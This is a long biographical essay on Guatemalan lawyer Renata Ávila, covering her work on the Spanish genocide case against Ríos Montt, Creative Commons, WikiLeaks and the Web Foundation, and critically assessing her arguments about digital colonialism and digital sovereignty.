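# Renata Ávila: from human rights law in Guatemala to the Open Knowledge Foundation

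## Who Renata Ávila is, and her human rights work in Guatemala

Renata Ávila Pinto (born 1981) is a Guatemalan lawyer who works on human rights and technology. Since October 2021 she has been chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), a British non-profit that has promoted open data and open knowledge since 2004. Before that she advised the World Wide Web Foundation on digital rights, ran the Latin American democracy group Ciudadanía Inteligente and joined the legal defence of Julian Assange and WikiLeaks.

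Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, applied to the internet and digital systems. Open knowledge is knowledge and data that anyone may use, change and share, subject at most to conditions such as giving credit. Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share.

In her first case with an international reach, Renata Ávila defended survivors of genocide in Guatemala, according to CCCB's *Renata Ávila* (2018), a biography from a cultural centre in Barcelona.

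### The war and the genocide

Guatemala had ten years of democracy before its civil war. Gonzalez, in a paper for a sociology conference in Buenos Aires, dates this period from the revolution of October 1944, which led to the election of Juan José Arévalo. The new government promoted industry, took public services back from foreign owners and wrote social and labour rights into the 1945 constitution. In 1954 a CIA-organised coup overthrew Arévalo's elected successor, Jacobo Árbenz. Ávila begins her account of the country with the coup. She said it destroyed "the dream of a different system for a small, farming nation" in *Digital Citizenship in the 21st Century*, a 2019 interview with Lomeña for the website openDemocracy.

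Guatemala's civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996. López Delgado (2013), in *Guatemala Lucha Contra la Impunidad*, traces it to the gap between a mostly indigenous population and the small non-indigenous minority that owned nearly all productive resources. This inequality gave rise to reform movements, and the state responded with force. More than 200,000 people died or disappeared, 83 percent of them indigenous. A UN-mandated truth commission reported in 1999 that state forces and paramilitary groups had committed 93 percent of the human rights violations, and that agents of the state carried out acts of genocide against Maya communities between 1981 and 1983.

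Ávila's own figures are higher. She told Lomeña that a quarter of a million people died, which is a fair rounding up, but also that almost a quarter of a million indigenous people were exterminated, which is more than López Delgado's numbers support.

The worst years were 1978 to 1983, under General Fernando Romeo Lucas García and then General Efraín Ríos Montt, who took power in a coup in March 1982 and lost it in another in August 1983. Using "scorched earth" tactics, the army killed villagers it suspected of helping the guerrillas, burned houses and crops, and hunted the people who fled. It wiped out 70 to 90 percent of the communities in the mainly Ixil Maya towns of Quiché province.

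Peace did not lead to trials in Guatemala. According to López Delgado, Ríos Montt and other commanders had immunity in 1999 because they held political posts. Ordinary cases also failed. One Ixil man later told a Spanish judge that he and his brother had done everything they could to bring their mother's killing before the Guatemalan courts, without success.

### Her training

Ávila was one year old when Ríos Montt seized power and fifteen when the war ended. She studied law at Universidad Francisco Marroquín in Guatemala City, then took a master's degree in intellectual property law at the University of Turin. re:publica's *Renata Avila*, a 2017 speaker's biography from a German digital conference, lists both degrees. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Renata Avila* lists them too, along with a diploma in international law from The Hague Academy.

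Neither biography gives years, but she had both degrees by the age of 27. Creative Commons' *Guatemala* listed her as "LL.M." (master of laws) while she was leading the drafting of the organisation's Guatemalan copyright licences, which came out in October 2008. The Hague diploma is undated, as is a fellowship at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the regional court that hears complaints against states in the Americas. Only re:publica mentions the fellowship, and OKFN's otherwise fuller list of her credentials omits it.

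### The Guatemala case in Spain's National Court

The survivors bypassed the Guatemalan courts by relying on universal jurisdiction, the principle that a national court may try certain grave crimes wherever they happened and whatever the nationality of the victim or suspect. Article 23.4 of Spain's law on the judiciary gave Spanish courts this power over genocide, terrorism, piracy and any other crime that treaties obliged Spain to prosecute, according to *Legal Issues* by the Center for Justice and Accountability (CJA), an American legal organisation that later led the Guatemala case. From 1996, Spanish judges used the article to investigate the military regimes of Argentina and Chile.

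Rigoberta Menchú, a K'iche' Maya activist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1992, filed her complaint with Spanish and Guatemalan organisations in December 1999. According to CJA, the filing followed the arrest in London of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Menchú accused eight senior officials, including Ríos Montt and Lucas García, of genocide, terrorism and torture. The evidence included the deaths of her mother and brother, whom the army had tortured and killed, and of her father, who had burned to death with more than thirty others when security forces attacked the Spanish embassy in 1980.

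*The Guatemalan Genocide Case in Spain* (Roht-Arriaza and Bernabeu, 2008), written by two lawyers on the case, describes how the complainants argued genocide. They argued first that the army had targeted Maya people as an ethnic group, and second that it had set out to eliminate part of the Guatemalan national group because of those people's supposed ideology. The second argument stretches the Genocide Convention, which protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones. The Spanish court had nevertheless accepted it in the Chilean and Argentine cases.

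Whether Spain could hear the case remained in dispute for nearly six years. Judge Guillermo Ruiz Polanco accepted the complaint on 27 March 2000, noting that some victims were Spanish and that Guatemala's courts had failed to investigate. Spanish prosecutors appealed, arguing that the complainants had not exhausted their remedies in Guatemala, and in December 2000 the National Court's criminal chamber sided with them. On 25 February 2003 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that the case could proceed only where there was a close tie to Spain. The ruling allowed claims over the Spanish citizens who had died but excluded those of the Maya survivors, who were the overwhelming majority of the victims.

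The Constitutional Court reversed this on 26 September 2005. It found that the statute based jurisdiction only on the nature of the crime, except that Spain could not try a suspect whom another country had already convicted, acquitted or pardoned.

A new judge, Santiago Pedraz, flew to Guatemala in June 2006 to hear the suspects, as Spanish procedure requires before any arrest warrant. The suspects stopped him with writs of *amparo*, a remedy against official acts that breach constitutional rights. He met survivors informally instead, returned to Spain, and on 7 July 2006 issued international arrest warrants for genocide, state terrorism and torture. Guatemala's Constitutional Court at first accepted the warrants. FIDH's *Exemplary ruling of the Spanish* reports that the court reversed its position in December 2007, rejecting both Spain's jurisdiction and the principle of universal jurisdiction.

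With no suspects to question, Pedraz called the witnesses to Madrid. CJA dates the first testimony to January 2008, but the day-by-day record in *Summary of Genocide Proceedings before the Spanish Federal Court* (Doyle, 2008) starts on 4 February and is the better evidence. Kate Doyle is an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that works with declassified documents. In her record, a man from near Nebaj testified that the army burned his house twice in 1982, and that he saw soldiers find and cut down the maize and fruit trees he had planted on a hidden plot in the mountains. A woman from Rabinal testified that soldiers had held her at a base for fifteen days and raped her repeatedly.

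Such accounts established what the troops had done. To hold a head of state responsible, the lawyers also had to establish the chain of command. Part of that evidence came from Allan Nairn, an American journalist who had interviewed officers at the time. They had told him that only three levels stood between them and Ríos Montt: a colonel, the army chief of staff and the defence minister. At a later hearing, a filmmaker screened footage from the war. *A Personal Account of Testifying at a Guatemalan Genocide Trial* (Doyle, 2012) describes one clip in which Ixil women grieve over relatives who had just died. The soldiers had told the film crew that guerrillas were to blame, but the women shouted into the camera, in Ixil, that the soldiers had done it.

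Spain never held a trial. The evidence went back to Guatemala, where a court convicted Ríos Montt of genocide and crimes against humanity on 10 May 2013. International Justice Monitor's *Rios Montt Convicted of Genocide and Crimes Against Humanity* (2013) gives the sentence as 80 years, 50 of them for genocide. Ten days later, Guatemala's Constitutional Court overturned the verdict. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor Without Borders* reports that the court did so over two strong dissents and ordered the prosecutors to reargue the latter part of their case. Ríos Montt went back to house arrest and died in 2018 without a final conviction.

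Almudena Bernabeu, the Spanish lawyer who led CJA's team, told López Delgado that the Spanish warrants had shaken Guatemala so much that judges and prosecutors there began to feel the trial had to happen at home. She is not a neutral witness, and a survivors' association had been pressing its own complaint in the Guatemalan courts since 2000. But the Guatemalan prosecution could use the testimony and documents her team had assembled, and the Spanish court was the first national court to let Maya survivors present evidence of the campaign against them.

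### Ávila's part in the case

Ávila was eighteen when Menchú filed the complaint, so she almost certainly worked on the case in its later stages, after CJA joined in 2006. The best press evidence is López Delgado's article of February 2013, which lists "Renata Ávila" among nine members of Bernabeu's legal team. The list is loose, since it also includes Doyle, who is not a lawyer, and it doesn't indicate what Ávila did.

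Doyle's list of the lawyers who took part in the February 2008 hearings does not include her. I would be wrong to treat that as a contradiction, were it not for

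## Digital rights: Creative Commons, WikiLeaks and the World Wide Web Foundation

Ávila came to internet policy through copyright, while she was still practising as a human rights lawyer. Her research on the internet and human rights began in 2006 according to her Creative Commons biography, but in 2009 according to Truthout's. Her earliest firmly dated internet work is a copyright licence from 2008.

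### Creative Commons

Under ordinary copyright, anyone who wants to copy, translate or adapt a work usually has to ask its owner first. Creative Commons, a non-profit that Lawrence Lessig and others founded in 2001, writes free standard licences that give permission to everyone in advance. All of them let people copy and share a work if they credit the author. The owner may also forbid commercial use or altered versions, or require altered versions to carry the same licence.

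Volunteers and copyright experts adapted the early Creative Commons licences to the laws of 60 jurisdictions, a process known as porting, according to Guzman in *Everything you need to know about the new version of Creative Commons*. Ávila led the work in Guatemala from her old university, Francisco Marroquín. Her team drafted a licence that requires credit, bars commercial use and makes adaptations carry the same terms. Creative Commons' *CC Guatemala enters public discussion* (2008) records that the draft went out for comment on 2 May, with a translation back into English and an explanation of the legal changes. The licence launched on 23 October. A work under this licence is not open knowledge by OKFN's definition, because a textbook publisher, for example, could not sell copies of it.

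The university and Ávila wanted the licences for different reasons. Creative Commons' launch announcement, *CC Guatemala* (2008), presents them as relief from "unnecessary legal obstacles", which suits a university with a free-market outlook. Ávila gave her own reasons eleven days after the launch in *Commoner Letter #2*, a fundraising letter to Creative Commons' supporters. She wrote that Guatemala's indigenous communities had their own scientific, technical and artistic knowledge, and that many of the country's Spanish speakers were cut off from it. She hoped the licences would help the two groups share. But the users she could name so early were not indigenous communities. They were the university itself and the education ministry, which was putting licensed books into a schools project. Licences also remove only legal barriers, and she mentioned linguistic, technical and social ones as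 well.

In December 2013 Creative Commons (2013) named Ávila one of eight new members of its global board. Four of the eight, including her, had represented the organisation in their own countries. Version 4.0 of the licences, released that November, had ended porting because it works in every country without adaptation.

Creative Commons' *Board Members* lists Ávila as a board member from 2014 to 2020, and its *Governance* now lists her on the advisory council, which has no seat on the board. Some biographies call her a board member and others an advisory board member, and both are right for their dates. The confusion persists partly because the organisation never updated her old biography.

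### Reporting and research

Ávila was already writing for Global Voices, an international citizen journalism project, when she launched the Guatemalan licences, and she continued to do so for more than a decade. Much of her writing there dealt with the same subject as her legal work, including reports on the Ríos Montt trial in 2013, killings of indigenous leaders and environmentalists, and the 2015 protests that ended in President Otto Pérez Molina's resignation. She had worked for the survivors in Spain, so she was not a detached reporter on the trial.

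She also wrote about using technology to hold governments to account. The Technology for Transparency Network, a Global Voices project, mapped such efforts around the world. In November 2010 she wrote a post for it on what campaigners could learn from Cablegate, WikiLeaks' release of some 250,000 US embassy cables (Global Voices, *Latest posts by Renata Avila from November, 2010*, 2010). By September 2011 she was co-leading the network's second phase, according to the Open World Forum's biography.

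Ávila then became a researcher in the Cyber Stewards programme at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance. According to Cyber Dialogue, she studied surveillance in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador and its effects on societies in transition.

Ávila's most substantial research from these years is a study of Guatemala for the Open Society Foundations, the grant-maker George Soros founded. *Mapping Digital Media* (Avila and Gutiérrez Valdizán, 2013) was part of a project in which local researchers in 60 countries examined how digital technology was affecting the news. Ávila was lead reporter, and the foundations published the study in January 2014. She and Gutiérrez Valdizán combined official statistics, telecoms data, figures from a market research company, interviews, and prices from 50 cable operators. They had no recent national audience data because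 none was public.

They found that the internet had changed little for most Guatemalans. Only about 16 percent of the population was online in 2010. The share with broadband is less clear. The summary puts it at 1 percent of the population, while a table in the body, which gives its sources, puts it at 10.3 percent. Mobile phones had spread much faster, to 20 million in a country of 14.5 million people. In 2010 the government had turned down a plan to lay fibre-optic cable in poor rural regions, although the World Bank had already granted a loan.

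Ownership of the older media was concentrated. Ángel González controlled four of the five terrestrial television channels and 90 percent of the audience, and he gave extra airtime to the candidates he favoured. Two families controlled four of the five main national newspapers. The state auctioned radio frequencies at prices non-profit community stations could not afford, so many broadcast illegally. It gave the National Academy of Mayan Languages a broadcasting licence but no budget, and banned it from carrying advertisements.

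These findings are relevant to the hopes Ávila expressed in her 2008 letter. Indigenous people were among the least likely to use the internet, and the mainstream media carried almost nothing in their languages. But the study does include one good example of the benefits of open licences. Plaza Pública, an online newspaper, produced more investigative reports in its third year than any other paper in the country, and its Creative Commons licence let other outlets reprint its stories, which brought them to people beyond its own website.

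### WikiLeaks and the legal team

Ávila and Gutiérrez Valdizán also used evidence from WikiLeaks, quoting a former US ambassador's low opinion of Guatemalan journalists. By then Ávila had been involved with WikiLeaks for several years, including early on as a source.

In August 2011 Ávila published an open letter about Daniel Domscheit-Berg, WikiLeaks' former spokesman. He had left in 2010 after falling out with its founder, Julian Assange, and had kept unpublished submissions. *Daniel Domscheit-Berg and the missing WikiLeaks documents* (2011), published by WL Central, a site that sided with WikiLeaks, summarises the letter. Ávila wrote that she had entrusted him with paper documents that had never appeared, and she doubted the account in his book. She said the papers contained proof of torture and abuse by a Latin American government.

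The letter came before the destruction of the files, although it is sometimes described as a response to it. WL Central was discussing the letter on 18 August. Four days later, *Ex-WikiLeaks Spokesman Destroyed Thousands of Unpublished Docs* (Moughty, 2011) reported that Domscheit-Berg had told *Der Spiegel* he had shredded more than 3,500 unpublished files to protect the people who sent them. He and WikiLeaks then disagreed about what the files had contained. It is unknown whether Ávila's papers were among them. For her, the danger was that evidence of torture would disappear, and destroying files to protect sources did not help a source who wanted publication.

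Her work as a lawyer for WikiLeaks is harder to describe, because none of her biographies names a hearing she argued or a brief she wrote. Her publisher credits her with a central role, but it has an interest in promoting her. re:publica's 2019 biography dates the work from 2009, which cannot refer to the extradition cases because Sweden began investigating Assange only in August 2010. In July 2012 WikiLeaks hired Baltasar Garzón to head its legal team, according to Democracy Now!'s *Pioneering Spanish Judge Baltasar Garzón to Head WikiLeaks Legal Team* (2012). Garzón was the Spanish judge who had ordered Pinochet's arrest in 1998, so Ávila was again working in a team under a Spanish lawyer with a background in universal jurisdiction. She was still on the team after Assange went to Belmarsh prison in London in 2019, according to KKFI's radio programme *In Defense Of Julian Assange*.

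She also held a post at the Courage Foundation, which Refinery29 describes as supporting whistleblowers and hacktivists facing persecution. re:publica's 2017 biography lists her as a trustee, while Creative Commons' biography lists her as a member of the foundation's advisory board. Angela Richter, a theatre director and friend of Ávila, wrote that Ávila worked there on strategy and campaigns to protect Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

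### The 2017 book and the argument over redaction

Richter's remark comes from the foreword to *Women, Whistleblowing, WikiLeaks* (2017), which records two conversations between Ávila, Richter and Sarah Harrison, a WikiLeaks journalist who had accompanied Snowden from Hong Kong to Moscow. The royalties went to the Courage Foundation, which Harrison had co-founded. Richter wanted to show how much women did in a field that the press treated as male. Ávila commented that being overlooked could give women more room to act. Meghan Van Portfliet points out in *Wikileaks*, a review written for the journal *ephemera* after Assange's arrest in 2019, that the book barely pursues the subject.

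The main criticism of WikiLeaks is that its releases named people whom exposure could put in danger. In November 2010, just before the embassy cables came out, Massimino (2010), the head of the American group Human Rights First, wrote to Assange in *WikiLeaks Please Protect Human Rights Activists* to warn him that the cables apparently named foreign activists who received US support, some of them in repressive countries. These activists did much the same work as Ávila. Domscheit-Berg had raised a similar objection inside WikiLeaks over the names of US informants in the Afghan and Iraq war logs. In September 2011, after a password to the full archive had leaked, WikiLeaks published all the cables without redactions, and its former newspaper partners condemned the decision.

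Ávila and her co-authors favour releasing leaked documents all at once. As Van Portfliet summarises their argument, Snowden gave his files to journalists, who published only a small part of them, and this gave governments the chance to persuade the journalists that the rest was too sensitive. A full release removes that chance. It also lets people in the countries concerned read the documents for themselves and decide what matters there.

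The second point is good, because an editor in London or New York had little reason to care what an ambassador thought of Guatemalan journalists, which Ávila used in her own study. But the argument applies to editors who hold back whole documents, not to the narrower request to remove the names of people at risk and publish the rest. In *Renata Avila, Sarah Harrison & Angela Richter, Women, Whistle-blowing, WikiLeaks*, a review for the British magazine *Peace News*, Carlyle (2018) objects to the insistence on full release and adds that WikiLeaks itself did not always follow it, "probably wisely".

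Carlyle also complains more broadly that the three women expect publication to change things almost by itself, and he quotes Ávila's remark that "classical forms of activism just didn't work any more". Her own reporting is evidence against that remark, since Guatemalans marched for months in 2015 before their president resigned. She may have made the remark before the protests, but the book came out two years after them.

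He also objects that the subject of Assange's own conduct is avoided. Ávila later gave a partial reply at a debate in December 2020, which Miren Gutiérrez wrote up for a Spanish journal in *WikiLeaks* (2021). She called it a mistake to identify WikiLeaks with Assange, because the project was collective and grew out of the free software and cryptography movements. This is reasonable as history but less convincing as an account of how decisions were made, given that Domscheit-Berg complained of a founder who ignored other people's views.

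Assange's case ended in a plea deal. The United States had charged him with 18 offences, and a British judge refused extradition in January 2021 because of the risk of suicide. The High Court reversed that ruling, and he remained in Belmarsh prison during further appeals until June 2024. He then pleaded guilty before a US court on the Pacific island of Saipan to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The judge noted that the US government had identified no personal victim, and sentenced him to the five years he had already served. He then flew home to Australia. The lack of an identified victim weakens the claim that the releases got people hurt, though it doesn't make the risk acceptable in hindsight. Press freedom groups had feared this outcome, a guilty plea under the Espionage Act for obtaining and publishing secrets.

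### The Web We Want campaign

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, set up the World Wide Web Foundation in 2009 to keep the Web open and useful to everyone. It closed in 2024. The foundation hired Ávila as global campaigns manager in February 2014, when she already sat on the council of experts for its Web Index, which compared countries. According to the Web Foundation (2014), she was to advance Web We Want, a campaign Berners-Lee had launched at a UN meeting in Geneva. The campaign was to use the Web's 25th anniversary that year to get millions of people to say what rights internet users should have, and then to press for those rights nationally and internationally.

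The campaign relied largely on public participation. It planned a three-part festival at London's Southbank Centre and asked the public to supply the programme. Global Voices Advox's *Latest posts by Renata Avila* includes her call for a "Think-In" on 5 September, an online brainstorming session linking London and Istanbul that anyone could join. She also wrote about threats such as a Spanish law that restricted linking to other sites. She later led a campaign for a week of action in Africa calling for more and better internet access.

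re:publica's 2017 biography puts the campaign's reach at more than 75 countries, while CNRS's *Renata Avila Pinto*, a profile from the French national research centre, puts it at up to 70 jurisdictions. The difference hardly matters, because neither figure measures results. A country could count because a local group held one event there. The campaign's stated aim was "real change at a national level and international level", and a list of countries cannot show whether it achieved any. By 2017 Ávila had become the foundation's senior digital rights adviser, and she left in 2018.

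### Brazil's Marco Civil

The law that supporters most often connect with the campaign is Brazil's *Marco Civil da Internet*, a bill of rights for internet users. The dates suggest that Ávila played only a small, late part in its creation, though profiles sometimes credit her with a role. Brazil's justice ministry began drafting the law in 2009 through an open online consultation, and the government sent the bill to Congress in 2011. It stalled there until Snowden's files showed that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. The lower house passed it on 25 March 2014, seven weeks after the Web Foundation announced Ávila's appointment, and Rousseff signed it on 23 April. Berners-Lee publicly endorsed the bill the day before the lower house voted. Brazilians wrote the text, and Ávila most plausibly contributed by helping to organise international support of that kind, though she may also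 have helped earlier as an activist.

The law established net neutrality, requiring internet providers to treat all data equally, whatever its content, origin or service, with narrow exceptions for technical needs and emergencies. Companies need a user's consent to pass on personal data, and the authorities need a court order to read private messages. A platform was liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove the post, with an exception for intimate images published without consent.

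Despite objections from privacy campaigners, the law obliges internet providers to keep connection records for a year and commercial online services to keep access records for six months, so that the police can ask for them. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled the law's protection for platforms partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content once someone has notified them, even without a court order.

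### Civil society at the OECD

By 2018 Ávila was also on the steering committee of the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), according to her profile for that year's Creative Commons summit. The council presents the views of non-profit groups to the OECD's committee on digital policy. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its recommendations often shape national laws. The council can comment on drafts and send speakers to meetings, but member governments make the decisions. Guatemala is not a member, so Ávila had a voice there through civil society that her government lacked.

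## How she came to write about digital colonialism

According to her biographies, Ávila began writing about digital colonialism in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures. One of the files he leaked showed that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, and she later cited the case when she argued for national control over critical technology. Her fullest early work on the subject is *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?* (Ávila Pinto, 2018), an essay for the Brazilian human rights journal *Sur*.

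*Sur* received the essay in May 2018, but much of it is older. The notes show that Ávila consulted many of her sources on 18 January 2016, while she was campaigning for the Web Foundation. Her job there included calling for more and better internet access. In the essay, she warned that the companies rushing to provide that access were making whole countries dependent on them.

Other writers were using the term by then. Nathan Schneider's *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* cites a 2016 work as well as Ávila's essays from 2018 and 2020, which it lists under two different surnames.

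### What she means by it

In a 2018 interview for Mozilla's Internet Health Report, Ávila defined digital colonialism as a "quasi-imperial power" over vast numbers of people without their explicit consent, which the dominant power exercises through rules, designs, languages, cultures and beliefs. She said the new empires control data and computing power, as older ones controlled trade routes, railways and precious metals. Her example was a change to the news feed that Facebook tested in Guatemala and five other countries in late 2017. Visits to publishers' pages fell at once. Facebook ended the test in March 2018, and users had no say in starting or ending it.

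Digital colonialism differs from data colonialism, a term from the scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian summarises data colonialism as the appropriation of people's habits and behaviour as data, on terms they formally accept but cannot negotiate. This happens to people in London as much as in Quiché. Ávila is more concerned with whether a country's government can replace its suppliers or set rules for them.

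Instead, Ávila wants what she calls digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or community to control the technology and data it depends on. This differs from privacy, because a country with an excellent privacy law could still run every ministry on servers that a foreign company can switch off.

### A few owners, mostly in one place

Ávila's argument in *Sur* starts from the claim that most of what anyone needs to get online belongs to companies under the jurisdiction of California. Facebook, Google, SpaceX and the satellite company OneWeb were racing to connect people who were still offline. New users typically joined under long private contracts that gave the company access to all their data, often in countries with little or no privacy law. She contrasts this with One Laptop per Child, an earlier project meant to help poor children learn to write code and build hardware, which they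 can't learn from a cheap phone that opens a preset list of websites.

She told the Internet Health Report that free connectivity was an ethical dilemma for her. Many Guatemalans had no other way to get information from beyond their villages, and a successful campaign against the free services could cut them off, at least for a time. India's experience suggests that banning such services doesn't always keep people offline. Its regulator banned them in February 2016, and later that year a new operator, Jio, brought tens of millions of people online with very cheap data. But Guatemala doesn't have the huge market that attracts investors to India.

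Ávila's own later work shows that the claim about a single jurisdiction is out of date. In 2022 the Spanish foundation Fundación Carolina and Oxfam Intermón published her paper on Latin America's digital transition, *Por una transición digital incluyente y justa, desde Latinoamérica al mundo*. It describes a market with fairly diverse suppliers, in which American companies lead, Chinese ones come second and Huawei is ahead in 5G. Having two rival suppliers gives a country some bargaining power, though not independence. Ávila fears that Washington will force governments to choose between them.

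### Why poorer countries do not build their own

According to the *Sur* essay, poorer countries lack the cables, servers and trained people, as well as the capital to experiment. Under trade law, a government that favours a local software company over a foreign one also risks a costly international dispute, and procurement rules generally reward the lowest price.

Ávila expected three new agreements to tighten these limits: the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a transatlantic treaty and a treaty on services. By the time *Sur* published the essay, the United States had left the first and negotiations on the other two had stalled, so this passage probably dates from the 2016 draft. Her worry was still sound. In the Fundación Carolina paper, she cites later treaties that require Mexico and Chile to let data flow abroad and bar them from making companies keep computing equipment within their borders.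 Chile is an awkward example, though, because it was a founding member of its digital agreement with New Zealand and Singapore and did not have the agreement imposed on it.

Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020, is the best counterexample to the claim that countries like Brazil cannot build their own digital systems. The central bank designed Pix, runs it and made the larger banks join, and no trade treaty prevented it from doing so. Individuals pay nothing to send money, and most Brazilian adults now use it.

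Pix weakens the 2018 argument more than the 2022 one. In the later paper, Ávila sorts Latin American countries into three groups, with Brazil among six leaders that can develop much of what they need and Central America in the weakest group. Strangely, she never mentions Pix there. She credits private banks with the spread of digital payments, though the region's outstanding public system would have been the best example to support her own remedy. Her view of trade pressure gained support in July 2025, when the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its electronic payment services.

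### What a supplier can do

Ávila's last premise is that whoever supplies a system can watch the people who depend on it, influence them or cut them off. Her evidence of surveillance came from Snowden's files, including a report that the NSA tampered with American-made routers bound for export. Her evidence of influence is more mixed. One clear case is ZunZuneo, a messaging service the US government secretly created to stir unrest in Cuba. She also cites an American investment fund that backed a new political party in Argentina, but concedes that the party failed.

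Ávila uses the payment blockade of WikiLeaks as her example of cutting off. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Western Union and PayPal stopped handling donations to the organisation, without a court order, after it began publishing the US embassy cables in 2010. Ávila says that there is often no remedy in such cases, even for citizens of the European Union. She leaves out an April 2013 ruling in which Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process the payments again. She also does not mention that she had done legal work for WikiLeaks, which she should have disclosed to readers.

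WikiLeaks is also not a government, so Ávila had to infer that the same could happen to one. A closer case came in October 2019, the year after her essay, when Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would close all their accounts because of US sanctions. Ordinary designers and students nearly lost their tools over a dispute between two governments, and Adobe changed course only when Washington gave it a licence.

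Her other main example contains an error. She writes that on 14 April 2008 Microsoft announced an end to security updates for Windows XP, leaving thousands of state systems exposed, including the border entry system of a Latin American country she does not name. Microsoft ended mainstream support on 14 April 2009 but kept issuing security updates until 8 April 2014, a date it had published years ahead, so governments had plenty of time to move to another system. The example really shows the danger of states putting off maintenance. Free software needs maintenance too, but anyone with the skills can repair it after the original developer stops supporting it.

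### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar is a harder test of her argument, because the harm there was much worse. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that for most users in Myanmar Facebook was the internet, that people had used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. According to a review that Facebook commissioned, the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

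This looks much like what Ávila describes. A foreign company became a country's main channel of information without hiring people who could read what appeared on it, and the victims could not hold it to account.

But Myanmar's own army committed the atrocities, and its officers ran covert propaganda pages on Facebook. The same army would have had influence over a national network. Facebook, a foreign company, finally removed the commander-in-chief's page in August 2018, and the generals blocked Facebook within days of the February 2021 coup. Myanmar's experience supports Ávila's case for local knowledge and accountability, but it is evidence against state control.

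### Free software and its limits

Most of the remedies Ávila proposes in *Sur* depend on governments. She wants constitutions to stop presidents from signing treaties that take away a country's power to protect rights at home, and to guarantee state control of critical infrastructure. She also wants public money for research and school curricula that prepare people for the next fifty years. As a quicker step, governments could require free software and open standards in whatever they buy.

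Several Latin American countries had already tried this. Ávila lists measures in Brazil and Venezuela from 2004, Ecuador from 2008, and Uruguay and Bolivia from 2013, often alongside programmes that taught children to use free software. She says Brazil and Venezuela acted before India, whose policy she dates to 2005, but the news report she cites for it is from March 2015.

She admits that adopting free software is not enough. Users expect speed and polish that public alternatives struggle to match, projects run out of money, and few reach a mass public unless a law and a budget support them. The 2022 paper supports her point. Brazil was saving €752 million a year on licences in 2006, by one estimate she cites, yet by 2020 fewer than 10 percent of government operating systems in the region were free software. New governments had dropped the policies. Argentina moved its civil servants' communications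 to a Facebook product in 2016, and El Salvador handed the digital platform for its public schools to Google.

Her best example of success is Uruguay's Plan Ceibal, which gave a laptop to every schoolchild and teacher from 2007. It reduced digital inequality in the poorest homes over fifteen years and continued through several elections.

### Sovereignty for whom?

The technology policy writer Akash Kapur warned in a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* essay, "The Rising Threat of Digital Nationalism", about governments that reassert control over the internet in the name of the nation. Repressive states can use digital sovereignty as cover for censorship. Slobodian likewise observes that the most powerful efforts to keep the Web within national borders have come from authoritarian countries, above all China.

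The *Sur* essay is open to this objection. In it, Ávila praises Cuba for building its own operating system and mentions Russia's plan to move to free software, but she doesn't discuss how either government treats its critics. In the 2022 paper, she credits Cuba and Venezuela with important advances in technological sovereignty, then reports a few pages later that Huawei supplies almost all of Cuba's internet infrastructure and much of Venezuela's. Sovereignty here seems to mean little more than not buying from American companies.

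Ávila does not seem to have answered Kapur directly. She complained in 2018 that critics were too quick to call any move towards independence "balkanisation" of the internet, and she has always tied sovereignty to human rights. In the later paper she wants the Inter-American human rights system to guide every platform in the region, and she warns that Latin American governments themselves could slide into digital authoritarianism. This answers the charge that she is indifferent to repression, but leaves open who would restrain a government that took control of the infrastructure and then ignored those rights.

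### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Colonial powers conquered territory and ruled it by force, which no technology company has done. When the Internet Health Report asked Ávila why she used the word "colonialism" when people were happy on Facebook, she replied that the situation was serious and that she could find no positive terms for it. Her answer justifies a negative word, but it doesn't explain why she chose "colonialism" over another negative word, such as "monopoly".

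Slobodian, who does not discuss Ávila, thinks the language of empire rouses people but explains little. In his view, colonial rule was hard for its subjects to miss, while most data collection is invisible. He adds that real empires relied on local middlemen and that people enjoy using their phones. Schneider accepts the colonial vocabulary but warns against loosely applying the language of military domination to data extraction. He argues that anyone who uses it should be ready to learn from the people who fought actual empires.

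Guatemala's history is a better defence of the term "digital colonialism" than the one Ávila gave. She begins her account of the country with the 1954 coup, which the CIA organised when Guatemala was formally independent. Outside powers can dominate a country without annexing it, and this is usually called "neocolonialism". Ávila was careful at first, giving her article in *Sur* a question as its title and calling the situation "close to colonialism".

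She was less careful by 2022, when she called a part of the EU's data protection law "undeniably colonial". Under that law, the European Commission decides whether another country protects personal data well enough for Europeans' data to flow there freely. Ávila describes this as a sovereign protecting its citizens wherever they are, but the law protects people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality. Other countries remain free to write their own rules, though their trade suffers if the Commission finds those rules inadequate, so her complaint about unequal power has some force. But if it is colonial to set conditions for the export of one's own residents' data, the sovereignty she recommends for Guatemala would be colonial too.

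### From a diagnosis to a regional plan

The British think tank Autonomy published Ávila's "Against Digital Colonialism" in 2020. "Tech Power to the People!", also from 2020, and a 2021 paper on a "digital new deal" for Latin America show her turning towards remedies.

By then she had political allies with similar aims. She advised on decentralised technologies for DiEM25, a left-wing European movement that the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis helped to found, and later joined its coordinating collective. She also co-founded the Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties, unions and movements that began work in 2020. Both groups organise across borders. Under her 2022 plan, Latin American states would do the same, negotiating with technology companies as a bloc and renegotiating their trade treaties together.

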